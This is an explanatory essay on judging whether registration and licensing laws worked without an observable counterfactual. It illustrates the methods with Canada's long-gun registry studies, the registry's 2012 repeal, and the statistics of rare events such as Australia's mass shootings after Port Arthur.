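# Judging Whether Mandatory Registration or Licensing Worked When the Alternative Cannot Be Observed

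## What registration and licensing do, and why their effects are hard to see

Governments often use registration or licensing to control activities that might cause harm. *Registration* requires people to tell an authority about an activity, but they don't need its permission. For example, anyone opening a café in England must first register it with the local council. The council can't refuse, but it learns where the kitchen is and can send an inspector. *Licensing* requires people to get an authority's permission before they carry out an activity. A person may not drive alone on public roads before passing a test, for instance, and the authority that grants the licence can also take it away.

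Statutes use the two words more loosely. Some laws set up a "register" but let an official keep people off it, which makes them licensing laws in the sense above.

Governments require registration or licensing for guns, banks, nuclear reactors, chemicals, medicines and many skilled trades. People usually ask whether a regime did any good some years after it began, when everyone doing the activity legally is already registered or licensed. Nobody can observe the same country without the law. Researchers call an assessment made after a rule has taken effect an *ex post evaluation*, and most of the difficulty is in working out what to compare the present with.

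### Five ways a regime can change outcomes

Suppose a country starts to license firms that rent out small motorboats, after years of letting anyone with a jetty do it. (The country, law and numbers are fictional.) The law could change the number of boating accidents in five ways.

The authority can refuse applicants, but this prevents accidents only if officials can tell dangerous applicants from safe ones, and sometimes they can't. The British government's *Guidance for conducting regulatory post implementation review* mentions medical standards for drivers with diabetes that classed some people as severe cases although they posed little danger to themselves or others.

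Some firms never apply. A careless owner who expects to fail the inspection may sell the business, as the legislature hoped, but a careful owner who rents out two boats in August may also sell to avoid the paperwork.

The authority can attach conditions to a licence, such as requiring life jackets in every boat and banning rentals in high wind. The same firms then stay in business but behave differently, partly because they could otherwise lose their licence.

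Registration and licensing also give officials information. They can use a register to plan inspections, warn every registered owner of a certain engine about a faulty fuel line, and trace a boat after a collision. This is the main way a pure registration scheme has an effect, though the duty to register may also put a few people off and takes everyone a little time.

A licence costs money and takes time to get, which raises the price of hiring a boat. Some customers then decide not to go out, and others borrow a relative's boat that has no life jackets. A firm that wants to introduce a safer hull may have to keep using its old boats until the new one is approved.

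An accident count combines the effects of all five channels. If 40 accidents in 400,000 trips become 20 accidents in 200,000 trips, the number of accidents has halved but each trip is as dangerous as before. A legislature might accept that result for explosives but not for boating. The channels can also offset each other, so a total that hardly changes may reflect both useful conditions and a harmful delay. All five also depend on people obeying the law. According to the British guidance, officials who forecast a rule's effects normally assume full compliance unless they have evidence against it, and a later review may be the first time anyone checks.

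### The counterfactual

Write Y for the number of accidents in a year, Y(1) for its value with the licensing law, and Y(0) for its value in the same country and the same year without the law. Then

*effect = Y(1) − Y(0)*

and only one of the two terms ever happens. Once the law is in force, Y(0) is the *counterfactual*: what would have happened to the same people, firms or places without the rule. Meroni (2025), in *Counterfactual Impact Evaluation in Action*, a presentation from the European Commission's research centre, defines a causal effect in the same way, as what one observes minus what one would have observed without the policy.

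The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. *Efficiency, Legitimacy, and the Administrative State* (DeCanio, 2021) illustrates it with a pupil who follows a new curriculum. The pupil gets a test score under the new curriculum but not the old, so nobody can observe what the change did for that pupil. An experiment that randomly assigns many pupils to one curriculum or the other can estimate the average effect, but not the effect on any single pupil.

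Evaluators also need to define Y(0) before estimating it. The British guidance allows the counterfactual to be either no intervention or a different form of intervention. For the boats, the alternative might be no law, a voluntary code or a plain register, and the effect of licensing depends on which one it is compared with. Repeal is a separate comparison. Gibson and Kenche (2024) point out in *Are regulations achieving their objectives?* that firms and households have already paid the costs of adjusting by the time a rule is removed, so removing it does not recreate the situation in which it was never introduced. A rule could therefore be worth keeping even if introducing it was a mistake.

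The obvious shortcut is to use last year as a stand-in for Y(0). Suppose the boating figures look like this:

| | Accidents |
|---|---|
| Year before the law | 100 |
| Year after, with the law: Y(1) | 120 |
| Same year, had there been no law: Y(0) | 150 |

Accidents rose by 20, and a newspaper could fairly report that they went up after licensing began. But cheap engines had brought many more people onto the water, and without the law there would have been 150 accidents. The true effect is 120 − 150 = −30. The before-and-after comparison has the wrong sign, because it adds two things together:

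*change seen = effect of the law + change that was coming anyway*

*+20 = −30 + 50*

This happens whenever the change that was already coming runs against the law's effect and is larger. The error can just as easily make a law look better than it is. Suppose automatic engine cut-outs were spreading and would have reduced accidents from 100 to 60 without licensing, but licensing pushed enough customers into borrowed boats that accidents fell only to 80. The country would see 20 fewer accidents than before, even though the law had caused 20. The British government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* therefore rates before-and-after designs as a weak estimate of the counterfactual, especially with a single data point on each side.

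The same problem arose after June 2019, when the British government banned letting agents in England from charging tenants most fees. A pandemic, higher interest rates and changes to landlords' tax relief followed, any of which could have moved fees or rents. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) independently checks the evidence behind British regulations. Its post *How do you know if a regulation worked?* (2026) describes how the economists Jan David Bakker and Nikhil Datta tried to separate the ban's effects from the rest. They applied regression, a statistical method that estimates the influence of one factor while holding other measured factors constant, to detailed records of lettings. They found that tenants saved £376, landlords lost £74 and agents lost £288, with no significant exit of landlords or agents from the market. A reader, Maureen Treadwell, objected under the post that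 agents may pass costs on only after a delay, and that a regression that ignores such lags could make distortions caused by the pandemic look like effects of the ban. Her objection is fair as a general warning, because regression removes only the influences that the analyst has measured and modelled properly.

### Why the comparison goes missing

Most regulations apply to everyone at once. According to the British guidance, this is the normal situation, and it may then be impossible to find a comparable unregulated group. DeCanio argues more generally that because a government has a monopoly on binding rules within its territory, it can run only one policy there at a time, which prevents anyone from observing the alternatives. This is true even if every official is honest, capable and devoted to the public interest. The argument has limits, since neighbouring countries may not adopt the rule,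 and legislators sometimes exempt small firms or phase a rule in. Kay and Migueis (2025), in *How to Design Rules for Ex-Post Evaluation*, urge regulators to do more of both, partly to make comparison possible. But for a national licensing law with one start date and no exemptions, DeCanio's description is about right.

A law's effect is also hard to detect when the harm it targets is rare. If boat hire led to a mass drowning once in twenty years on average, a five-year review would probably find no such disaster, whether or not the law had worked. Even Y(1), the observed outcome, is then weak evidence about the underlying risk. Such a study has low *statistical power*, meaning a small chance of detecting a real effect.

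Registration and licensing deter some firms without leaving a record of them. Researchers can read a refused application, but they have no file on a firm that looked at the form and gave up, or on one that an entrepreneur would have founded in a freer market. The loss of these projects may be serious in itself. It also makes it hard to learn from comparing today's licence holders with the firms of ten years ago, because any difference mixes the effect of better conduct with the effect of a different set of firms.

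Licensing can also move activity elsewhere. If the boat country and its neighbour each had 50 accidents a year, licensing might drive enough hire firms across the border to make it 40 and 60. Anyone who uses the neighbour as the comparison will conclude that the law prevented 20 accidents, even though the two countries together have as many as before. Substitution within a country can mislead in a similar way. When British officials reviewed the compulsory 5p charge on single-use plastic bags, they took growing demand for sturdier "bags for life" as a sign of success. Gibson and Kenche object that it might have meant the opposite, since each of those bags has a higher environmental impact and breaks down less easily. The RPC rated the review not fit for purpose.

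Governments also tend to introduce several reforms at once. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010, a bank whose assets passed $50 billion became subject to new rules on stress testing, liquidity and risk management at the same time. Kay and Migueis think that a researcher can still learn something when one rule has a distinct direct target, as a liquidity rule does in a bank's holdings of easily sold assets. This doesn't work when every reform in the package aims at the same outcome, as boat licensing, a new coastguard station and a drink-boating ban all would. It can also be hard to tell when a reform began to have an effect. Regulators proposed one part of the liquidity rules in 2016, finalised it in February 2021 and put it into effect that July. If a bank began to adjust in 2017, several years of the "before" data would already include its response to the rule.

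The last reason is that legislatures often act just after something terrible happens. Suppose fatal boating accidents occur independently of one another, at a steady average of four a year. By chance alone, there will be nine or more in about two years per century. Parliament passes its licensing law after such a year. Even if the law does nothing, the expected number for the following year is four, and there is about a 98 per cent chance of fewer than nine. If the law is harmful and raises the average to five, that chance is still 93 per cent. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*: an extreme measurement is partly due to luck, which does not usually repeat. Francis Galton described it in the nineteenth century, after noticing that very tall parents have children who are, on average, shorter than they are.

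Selection of this kind can also work against a law. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, surveys how its members review their rules. Its *Ex post evaluation* warns that without a systematic requirement to review rules, governments may choose which ones to review in response to regulatory failures. A rule reviewed just after its worst year will look worse than it is, and any amendment that follows will appear to have fixed the problem.

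### "No evidence of an effect" and "evidence of no effect"

One hypothetical study of the boating law estimates that accidents fell by 10 per cent, with a margin of error from a 50 per cent fall to a 60 per cent rise. Another estimates no change, with a margin from a 2 per cent fall to a 2 per cent rise. Headlines would probably report both as "licensing made no difference", but only the second study supports that claim. The first found no evidence of an effect, and its result is compatible both with a law that halves accidents and with one that makes them much more common. The second offers evidence that the law had no effect, or at least none larger than 2 per cent.

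Whether 2 per cent is small enough to ignore depends on the harm. A 2 per cent reduction in grazed knees can be ignored, but the same reduction in the risk of an accident that could kill thousands might justify the whole regime. For such an accident, a study would need a far narrower margin before anyone could call the law useless. The margin also covers only chance error. A before-and-after comparison with plenty of data could estimate the change in the table above very precisely, at +20 per cent, and still get the sign of the law's effect wrong.

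When a study is inconclusive, the decision depends on which side has the burden of proof. British reviewers can recommend keeping, changing, removing or replacing a measure, and the *Guidance for conducting regulatory post implementation review* sets no presumption among these options unless the law contains a sunset clause, a date on which it lapses automatically. In that case, the presumption is that the law should expire unless somebody makes the case for another option. The same inconclusive study could therefore lead to a licensing regime expiring if it has a sunset clause, but continuing if it doesn't.

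### How governments review their rules

Britain has one of the more formal systems for reviewing regulations. When ministers make secondary legislation, the detailed rules issued under an Act of Parliament, they must either include a duty to review it, generally within five years, or publish a statement explaining why a review would not be appropriate. The responsible department writes the review, called a *post-implementation review*, and the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) scrutinises the larger ones.

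The department reviews a regulation more thoroughly when the stakes are higher. Under the guidance, a net cost to business above £50 million a year calls for a substantial study. Below £10 million, a light-touch review based on existing monitoring data and the opinions of those affected is usually enough. In one example, officials reviewing safety rules for the Channel Tunnel read the management records and wrote to the five organisations directly affected. Three replied, and the review recommended keeping the rules. That was a sensible amount of effort for a minor change, but the review did not estimate Y(0), the outcome without the rules. Under the guidance, reviewers who have no comparison group should acknowledge that outside factors may have influenced the outcome.

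There seems to be no published count of how many reviews estimate a counterfactual, but indirect evidence suggests that only a minority do. RPC staff and members say they see too many reviews that describe what happened but cannot explain why. The *Interim GMPP evaluation review (Phase 1)*, which covers Britain's largest government projects, found robust plans for an impact evaluation in 53 of 244 cases (22 per cent). Those are spending projects such as railways and IT systems, which get more money and attention than most regulations, so the share for regulations could well be lower. In the United States, official reviews rarely compare the original rule's costs and benefits after the fact, according to *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*. Regelrådet's *EU conference shows the need to improve quality of evaluations* (2025) reports that the European Union's own scrutiny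 board found the quality of the Commission's evaluations at an all-time low in 2024, with many of them relying on the opinions of small, self-selected groups.

OECD guidance sets a higher standard than this practice. It says reviewers should ideally compare observed impacts with a counterfactual, and suggests looking at similar jurisdictions that handle the same problem differently. It also recommends deciding what data a review will need while the rule is still being written. OECD members fall short of this standard. In 2024, their average score for methods in reviewing primary laws was 0.36 out of 1. Seven of the 38 countries required periodic reviews of all primary laws, and 14 required none.

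Many British reviews also come late. Gibson, who chaired the RPC at the time, reports in the paper with Kenche that departments had finished fewer than 40 per cent on time since 2018 and face no consequences for missing the deadline. The backlog fell from more than 80 overdue reviews in April 2025 to 47 that December, but the RPC's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026) still counted 47 in May 2026. Australia completes nearly all the reviews it requires, which Gibson and Kenche attribute to public lists of the missing ones and reminders from the prime minister. A review finished on time can still contain a poor comparison.

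The RPC's *From review to reform* (2026) describes many cases in which no department acted on a review's well-supported recommendation to amend a rule. For the plastic bag charge, officials carried out their review only in May 2021, three months after the government had decided to double the charge.

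## Before-and-after studies when a whole country is covered

When a licensing law takes effect across a whole country on a single date, the country's own past is often the only available comparison. An *interrupted time series* uses many years from before the law, not just the last one. The analyst fits a trend to those years, extends it to estimate what would have happened without the law, and takes the difference between that estimate and what actually happened as the law's effect.

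### Fitting the trend and reading the gap

The usual equation is

*Y = a + b·time + c·after + d·(time since the law) + error*

Y is the outcome, such as the number of accidents in a year. "Time" counts the years from the start of the data. "After" is 0 before the law begins and 1 from then on. "Time since the law" is 0 until the law begins and then runs 1, 2, 3 and so on. The analyst uses the data to estimate the starting level (a), the yearly change before the law (b), the one-off jump or drop when the law begins (c), and how much the yearly change differs after the law (d). The error is the part of each year's outcome that the other terms don't explain.

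If a = 100 and b = −4 in the fictional boating country, accidents fall to 60 by year 10. The licensing law begins in year 11. Extending the old trend gives 56 accidents for that year and 40 for year 15. If the country actually has 50 and 26, the gaps are −6 and −14. The effect in the law's *k*th year is c + d·k, so these gaps fit c = −4 and d = −2. A ban on leaky boats might reduce accidents at once, which would show up in c, while a training requirement would work slowly as new skippers replace old ones, and its effect would show up in d.

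The estimate of the law's effect depends on the extended line, which nobody can check. In this example, the line reaches zero in year 25 and then gives a negative number of accidents. Real declines flatten out before that, so the true figures end up above the line and a harmless law can look harmful.

The start date matters just as much. Suppose a law does nothing for three years, while officials set up the system, and then prevents 10 accidents every year after that. An analyst with six years of data who counts from the day the law passed sees gaps of 0, 0, 0, −10, −10 and −10. The best-fitting values are c = +4 and d = −2.6, which look like a slight rise in accidents followed by steady improvement. Extending that trend to the tenth year gives an effect of about −22, more than twice the real one. An analyst who allows for the three-year delay gets c = −10 and d = 0 from the same data.

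If the years vary independently, ten years of data after a law give an estimate of the new slope nearly three times as precise as five years do. The estimated trend also depends on which year the series starts. *L'effet de la Loi C-68 sur les homicides au Québec* (Linteau and Blais, 2012) charts Quebec's rate of homicide with handguns and other tightly controlled guns, which fell until 1980, rose to a peak in 1991 and then dropped. A trend line would slope up if fitted to the 1980s and down if fitted to the few years after 1991.

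Researchers can partly correct for some of these problems. Neighbouring years often resemble each other, for instance because a gang feud lasts more than a year, so thirty yearly figures hold less information than thirty independent ones. *ARIMA* models allow for this by letting each year's figure depend on earlier ones. Researchers can also track an outcome that the law should not affect, such as homicides by other methods in the case of a gun law. If these fall alongside gun homicides, something other than the law is probably contributing to the decline. If they rise as gun homicides fall, killers may be switching weapons.

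### Canada's 1995 gun law

Bill C-68, which the Canadian Parliament passed in 1995, required every gun owner to hold a licence and register each gun. Officials screened applicants and could revoke a licence if an owner became dangerous. They also had to approve each transfer of a gun, so even registration involved some permission. Owners already had to register handguns and other restricted weapons, so the big change was for *long guns*, meaning rifles and shotguns, which people mostly keep for hunting.

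The law took effect in stages:

| Year | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1995 | Parliament passed the law |
| 1996 | Tougher minimum sentences for gun crime began |
| 1998 | Licensing and registration began |
| 2001 | Licences became compulsory for owners |
| 2003 | Registration became compulsory for long guns |
| 2012 | Parliament abolished the long-gun registry |

An analyst could defend several of these years as the start. Mauser (2007), in *Hubris in the North*, notes that the government did not declare the system complete until 2004. Two earlier laws also complicate the before-and-after comparison. Bill C-51 of 1977 required a certificate to acquire a gun, and Bill C-17 of 1991 tightened the checks and added storage rules. In Quebec, gun homicide peaked in 1975, before any of the three laws, so a falling rate after 1998 is by itself weak evidence that the system worked.

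Blais, Gagné and Linteau (2011), in *L'effet des lois en matière de contrôle des armes à feu*, tracked homicide rates by province from 1974 to 2004. They found that gun homicides fell by 5 to 10 per cent, depending on the province, after C-51 and C-68. The fall was clearest for shotguns and hunting rifles, and homicides by other methods did not rise to offset it. They attributed the fall to reduced access to guns rather than longer sentences.

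That study did not separate immediate effects from gradual ones, but Linteau and Blais did in a follow-up that covered only Quebec from 1974 to 2006 and dated the law to 1998. They worried that earlier studies disagreed because each had adjusted for different background factors, so they ran 93 versions of the equation for each type of homicide, with different combinations of factors such as unemployment, beer consumption and the share of young men in the population. For long guns, d was negative in all 93 versions and at least marginally significant in 48, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce an estimate so far from zero. For all guns together, d was also negative in every version, but at least marginally significant in only 28. Linteau and Blais concluded that the law was associated with a gradual fall in long-gun homicide, which would be consistent with its five-year phase-in.

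The 93 versions reuse the same 33 yearly figures, only nine of them from after the law began, so they are far from being 93 separate pieces of evidence. They test whether the result holds when one kind of choice in the analysis changes. All 93 versions estimated an extra fall in long-gun homicide, but its size ranged from 0.010 to 0.096 per 100,000 people per year, almost a tenfold spread.

In *Canadian Firearms Legislation and Effects on Homicide 1974 to 2008* (2012), Caillin Langmann, a researcher at McMaster University, applied three statistical methods to Statistics Canada figures. In a brief to Parliament, Langmann reports that no significant association between the gun laws and homicide remained after adjustment for socioeconomic factors.

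In *Effect of firearms legislation on suicide and homicide in Canada*, Langmann (2020) extended the period to 2016 and compared the change in gun deaths with the change in other deaths, using 1991, 1994 and 2001 as the dates of new rules. He found no benefit for male or female homicide. Among men aged 45 to 59, gun suicides fell but hangings rose. The ratio for all suicides in this group after 1991 was 0.994, with a margin of uncertainty from 0.978 to 1.010, where 1 means no change.

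Researchers using this design need to check the overall suicide rate. If a man who would have shot himself hangs himself instead, gun suicides fall by one and other suicides rise by one. The gap between the two series then changes by two, although the total number of suicides is the same.

### Why similar data gave different answers

Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Long guns account for only part of gun homicide, so a real fall in long-gun killings may barely change the total. If they made up a quarter of gun homicides, a 20 per cent fall would reduce the total by 5 per cent, which would be hard to detect in yearly data. For this reason, Linteau and Blais argue for splitting the figures by weapon. They also prefer provincial figures to national ones, because provinces enforce the law and some may enforce it more strictly than others.

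Critics of the registry want it judged by more than gun deaths. Mauser points out that Allan Rock, the minister who introduced the law, promised less violence and fewer suicides in general. Between 1998 and 2005, gun deaths fell but the total homicide rate rose by 9 per cent. Mauser is right that no lives are saved if people simply switch to other weapons. But his 9 per cent figure compares only two years and doesn't account for the trend. He also reports that gang homicides more than doubled over the same period, and a register of hunting rifles may have had little effect on those.

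In another brief to Parliament, Langmann suggests that his results could be explained by people switching methods or by the laws not reaching illegally obtained guns. He adds that he knows of no Canadian research with reliable statistical models that contradicts him. Blais and colleagues did publish contrary results, so the dispute is about which models are reliable.

Several of these researchers have publicly taken sides on gun control. Global News' *Gun control homicide rates not linked* describes Langmann as a vocal opponent of gun control who favours social programmes instead. The introduction to Mauser's *Dix allégations fausses de la coalition pour le contrôle des armes* presents him as a representative of the National Firearms Association, a gun owners' group. Blais co-wrote a submission from Quebec's public health institute to the parliamentary committee considering a bill to abolish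 the registry. He and Linteau cite that submission to support the view that gun control generally prevents gun homicides. These positions are a reason to look closely at choices that could have been made differently, such as the start date and the outcome, though they don't make the estimates wrong.

In *Effet de l'assouplissement du contrôle des armes à feu sur les homicides*, a master's thesis that Blais supervised, Viau-Deschênes (2018) found no reduction in long-gun homicide after C-68 in Quebec, Ontario or Alberta. Her data cover 1974 to 2016, and she tried both 1996 and 1998 as start dates, keeping whichever fitted better. With only 43 yearly figures per province, she left out background factors and instead tested whether the model showed effects for invented laws in 2005, 2006 and 2007. If it does, it is probably picking up something other than legislation. The check is imperfect,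 because a model with a break in 2005 and none in 1998 can attribute to 2005 part of a real change that began in 1998. She suggests that her longer series may explain why her results differ from her supervisor's, since an early effect could have faded.

Her figures for Ontario show how projecting a straight-line trend can mislead. Long-gun homicide there seemed to *rise* gradually after 1998, relative to the earlier trend. But by her own coefficients, that trend would have reached zero in about 2005, so the actual rate was almost certain to end up above it. She attributes the rise to other factors, because she also found one when she tested an invented law in 2005. The most likely factor seems to be that the rate was becoming too low to keep falling as fast.

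In Quebec, homicides with handguns and prohibited weapons fell faster after 1996. In spring 2001, police carried out mass arrests of Hells Angels members, and these homicides dropped sharply between 2001 and 2002. When Viau-Deschênes added the police operation to her model, the law's estimated effect shrank slightly and the model fitted better. Licences became compulsory for gun owners in the same year as the arrests, and yearly data from one province cannot cleanly separate their effects.

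Together, these studies give weak support for an effect on long-gun homicide and almost none for an effect on homicide overall. They don't rule out a modest benefit, because yearly variation could easily obscure one.

### What the Auditor General found

Canada's Auditor General, who examines federal spending for Parliament, reported in *Costs of Implementing the Canadian Firearms Program* (2002) that the Department of Justice had not given Parliament enough information to scrutinise the programme or to understand why its cost had risen so steeply. By March 2005 the net cost had reached $946 million.

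The Auditor General of Canada's *Canadian Firearms Program* (2006) found that the Canada Firearms Centre, the agency in charge, had set no performance targets. The Centre reported activities, such as issuing licences and registering guns, but gave no evidence of how these reduced deaths, injuries or threats. It answered that statistical and data problems made the connection hard to establish. A separate government evaluation had concluded that the programme would have to run longer before anyone could determine its outcomes.

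Neither of these audits tested whether the registry saved lives, so neither proves that it failed. The Auditor General, Sheila Fraser, explained in her *Opening Statement to the Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2003) that her office had no mandate to review the merits of the policy.

The 2006 audit recommended that the Centre set out a *results chain*, an account of how each activity should lead, step by step, to the final goal. For a gun register, an accurate record might let police know which guns a dangerous owner has, and then remove them. Officials can check those steps even when there are too few deaths to show whether the register worked. The Auditor General found weaknesses in these steps in Canada. The Centre had no formal process for following up revoked registrations with the police, so it could not report what the revocations had achieved. After October 2004, almost 142,000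 registered guns changed hands and went through their first physical or telephone check. The make was wrong on 12 per cent of certificates and the serial number on 3 per cent. Such errors make a register less useful to investigators, but they can't be used to estimate lives saved or lost.

### What a repeal adds

In a report critical of Canada's recent gun restrictions, the Macdonald-Laurier Institute (2026), a think tank there, states that there is no evidence in the literature that registering long guns reduces gun crime. This is close to right for registration alone, because licensing and registration began together in 1998, and Linteau and Blais acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of the two.

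Bill C-19, which took effect in Canada on 5 April 2012, separated registration from licensing. It ended the duty to register most long guns and ordered the destruction of the records, but owners still needed licences and handguns stayed on the register. The change happened almost at once, which avoids most of the argument over start dates. Quebec fought the destruction of its records in court, and its residents had to keep registering long guns until 2015. Quebec is therefore a useful check, because any change there in 2012 must have a cause other than the repeal.

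Viau-Deschênes found no significant change in long-gun homicide after 2012 in any of the three provinces. She found an apparent drop in Alberta's handgun homicides, but a repeal confined to long guns is unlikely to have caused it. She ran 54 analyses and treated results as significant at the 10 per cent level, so a few chance findings were to be expected.

Her null result is also much less precise than it sounds. In Ontario, the estimated immediate change was +0.011 long-gun homicides per 100,000 people, and her figures imply a margin of error from about −0.10 to +0.12. The rate before the repeal was itself below 0.1, so long-gun homicide could have doubled without the study detecting it. In her abstract she suggests that tightening or loosening controls on long guns has no effect on long-gun homicide, but five years of data can't support a claim that strong. In the text she is more careful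 and says that effects may appear later.

Even a precise estimate would not have measured what the registry did when it was new. The two effects are different comparisons:

*effect of adopting = Y(registry) − Y(never had a registry)*

*effect of repealing = Y(registry abolished) − Y(registry kept)*

Repealing a registry has the opposite effect of introducing one only if a country that has abolished its registry is just like one that never had it. There are good reasons to doubt this in Canada. Someone who sold an old shotgun in 2002 to avoid the paperwork did not necessarily buy another in 2012, owners who had started locking up their guns may have kept doing so, and licence holders had already been screened. Suppose the registry had prevented 20 deaths a year and these lasting changes still prevented 15 after it closed. Repeal would then cause 5 extra deaths a year, and anyone who took 5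 as the number the registry had prevented would be measuring only a quarter of its real effect.

Before Canada repealed its long-gun registry in 2012, officials had to approve every transfer of a long gun. Afterwards, a private seller could ask them to confirm that the buyer had a licence but did not have to, so the repeal removed a check on sales as well as a database. Owners might also take a repeal as a sign that the remaining rules don't matter much. The Conservative government had pledged to scrap the registry years earlier, so some people may have stopped registering guns before 2012, which would make it less clear when the change began.

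Other repeals provide little evidence about the effects of a register. New Zealand dropped its long-gun register in 1983, and Viau-Deschênes found no published study of the result. She cites two studies of American states where gun homicides rose after a repeal, but those states had abolished permit requirements, not registers.

A government deciding whether to keep paying for an old registry needs to know the effect of repealing it, while a country deciding whether to create one needs to know the effect of adopting it. These effects can differ. If most of the benefit came from a one-time clear-out of unwanted guns, closing the registry might lead to few deaths even though opening it had prevented many. Canada's repeal provides very little evidence about the effect of adopting a registry.

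## What a few events, or none, can show

Researchers struggled to find an effect of Canada's gun law even with dozens of homicides a year to study. Many licensing laws target much rarer events, such as massacres or reactor accidents, and none may occur in the years after the law passes. Their absence can be strong evidence that the law worked or almost none, depending on how many events people should have expected without the law.

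### The chance of seeing nothing

Suppose a harm happens at a steady average rate, and one event makes the next neither more nor less likely. Cut the period into *n* short slices. The chance of an event in any one slice is about rate × time ÷ n, so the chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − rate × time ÷ n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches

*P(no events) = e^(−rate × time)*

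where e is about 2.718. This is the simplest case of the *Poisson distribution*, which also gives the chance of one event, two events and so on.

In the fictional boating country, a mass drowning happened once in twenty years on average. The chance that a five-year review finds no mass drownings is e^(−0.25), or 78 per cent, if licensing does nothing, and 88 per cent if it halves the risk. A clean record is therefore only slightly more likely under a very good law than under a useless one, so it is weak evidence that licensing worked.

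The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the risk. Suppose *n* boat trips pass without a drowning, and each trip has the same small risk *p*. The chance of no drownings is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent and take logarithms:

*n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3*

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so *p ≈ 3/n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 60,000 trips without a drowning, the 95 per cent upper limit is 1 in 20,000 trips. For a harm counted by the year, the limit is 3 divided by the number of years. Five years without a mass drowning in the boating country give a limit of 0.6 a year, which is twelve times the old rate. The review therefore can't rule out that the law made things much worse.

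### How long a review would have to wait

Suppose officials know the old rate exactly and will announce a fall only if so few events occur that an unchanged rate would produce that few or fewer at most 5 per cent of the time. They also want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall if the law has halved the rate, which is called the test's statistical power.

They have to wait until the old rate would have produced about 19.4 events. At that point an unchanged rate gives 12 or fewer events only 5 per cent of the time, while a halved rate gives 12 or fewer about 82 per cent of the time. The wait is 19.4 divided by the old rate:

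| Old rate | Years needed to detect a halving |
|---|---|
| 10 a year | 2 |
| 1 a year | 19 |
| 1 in 10 years | 190 |
| 1 in 100 years | 1,900 |

In practice, officials have to estimate the old rate from past events, which roughly doubles the wait if the "before" period is as long as the "after" period. Nobody can keep everything else constant for 190 years, which is one reason safety agencies also count near misses.

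Morral (2022), in *The Gun Laws That Work, and the Gun Laws That Don't*, notes that mass shootings declined, by some definitions, while the American federal ban on assault weapons was in force. But they are so rare, and their number varies so much from year to year, that researchers would have trouble detecting even a fairly strong effect of the ban.

A British comparison has the same weakness. Langmann (2025), in *A critical Response to "How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality"*, counts five shootings with at least four victims in the 37 years before Britain banned semi-automatic rifles in the 1980s, and four in the 36 years after. He reports that the difference is not statistically significant. But with only five shootings before the ban, the difference could have been significant only if there had been none after it. If the ban had halved the rate, the chance of seeing none was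 about 9 per cent.

### Australia after Port Arthur

On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later Australia's federal and state governments agreed on a set of gun laws, the National Firearms Agreement. The governments banned semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and pump-action guns, bought back about 650,000 of them, and tightened the rules for everyone who still owned a gun.

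In the 18 years up to and including Port Arthur, Australia had 13 shootings in which at least five people died, not counting the killer. In the next 22 years it had none. Chapman, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *Fatal firearm incidents before and after Australia's 1996 National Firearms Agreement*, put the probability of such a difference arising by chance at 1 in 200,000.

The simplest method is to treat the old rate as known. Thirteen shootings in 18 years is 0.72 a year. At that rate, we would expect about 16 in the next 22 years, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−15.9), or about 1 in 8 million.

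But 13 is itself partly luck. An underlying rate of 0.38 a year could have produced 13 shootings in a bad run, and at that rate the chance of 22 clean years is about 1 in 4,700. A better method takes the total of 13 as given and looks only at when the shootings happened. If the rate never changed, each shooting was equally likely to fall anywhere in the 40 years, so it had an 18 in 40 chance of falling in the first 18. The chance that all 13 did is

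*(18/40)¹³ ≈ 1 in 32,000*

This result is less extreme because it allows for uncertainty about the old rate as well as the new one. The published figure lies between the two results. A standard likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well one constant rate and two separate rates fit the data, gives about 1 in 190,000 for these counts, so Chapman and colleagues probably used something like it. That test relies on an approximation designed for large counts, and it overstates the evidence when one count is zero.

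Each of these numbers is the probability that an unchanged rate would produce a record this lopsided. It is not the probability that luck explains the record, which also depends on how plausible the other explanations are. Philip Alpers, one of Chapman's co-authors, mixed up the two in the University of Sydney's *Gun laws stopped mass shootings in Australia* (2018) when he said that "the odds against this hypothesis are 200,000 to one".

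The headline of that press release also claimed too much. By the rule of three, 22 years without a mass shooting put the upper limit on the annual rate at 3/22, or about one every seven years. The record was good evidence of a large fall, but it was still consistent with several more mass shootings in Australia over the following decades.

### Clusters and a start date chosen by a massacre

The calculation assumes that someone picked 1996 without looking at the data, but governments acted because of Port Arthur, so the "before" period was bound to end with a massacre. Leaving out Port Arthur gives a probability of (18/40)¹², or 1 in 14,500.

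The shootings before it matter more. Eleven of the 13 happened in the ten years from 1987, and only two in the eight years before that. The researcher Samara McPhedran argued that the long gap after 1996 might be a return to normal after an unusual decade. If 1979 to 1986 is the right comparison, the chance that both shootings from that period would fall in the first 8 of 30 years is (8/30)², or 1 in 14, which would not persuade many people.

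McPhedran's comparison has its own problem, because it excludes the decade with the most mass shootings on the grounds that it had so many. The result also depends heavily on which earlier shootings are counted. The comparison counts two from those early years, but fuller lists of Australian mass shootings include four, among them a 1984 gunfight between motorcycle gangs at Milperra in which seven people died. With four, the result is 1 in 200.

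Mass shootings may also come in clusters, for instance if one killer imitates another. Four of the 13 took place in 1987. If shootings were independent and occurred at a steady rate, the chance of at least one of the 18 years having four or more would be about 11 per cent, so this is only weak evidence of clustering. If they were clustered, the 13 shootings would provide less information than 13 independent events. If they were six outbreaks, for example, the probability would become (18/40)⁶, or 1 in 120.

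A fall of some kind still looks likely under most of these assumptions. What doesn't survive is the precision of "1 in 200,000".

### What counts as a mass shooting

RAND (2026), an American research organisation, notes that estimates of how common mass shootings are, and whether they are increasing, vary with the definition used. Because there are so few events, each decision about what to count can change the result substantially.

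The criminologist Gary Kleck wrote the most detailed critique of the Australian figures in January 2018. *Submission by Bryan Finlay* includes it as part of an argument to a Tasmanian parliamentary committee for ending the registration of ordinary rifles and shotguns. Kleck was responding to an earlier study by the same group, but that study used the same list of 13 shootings.

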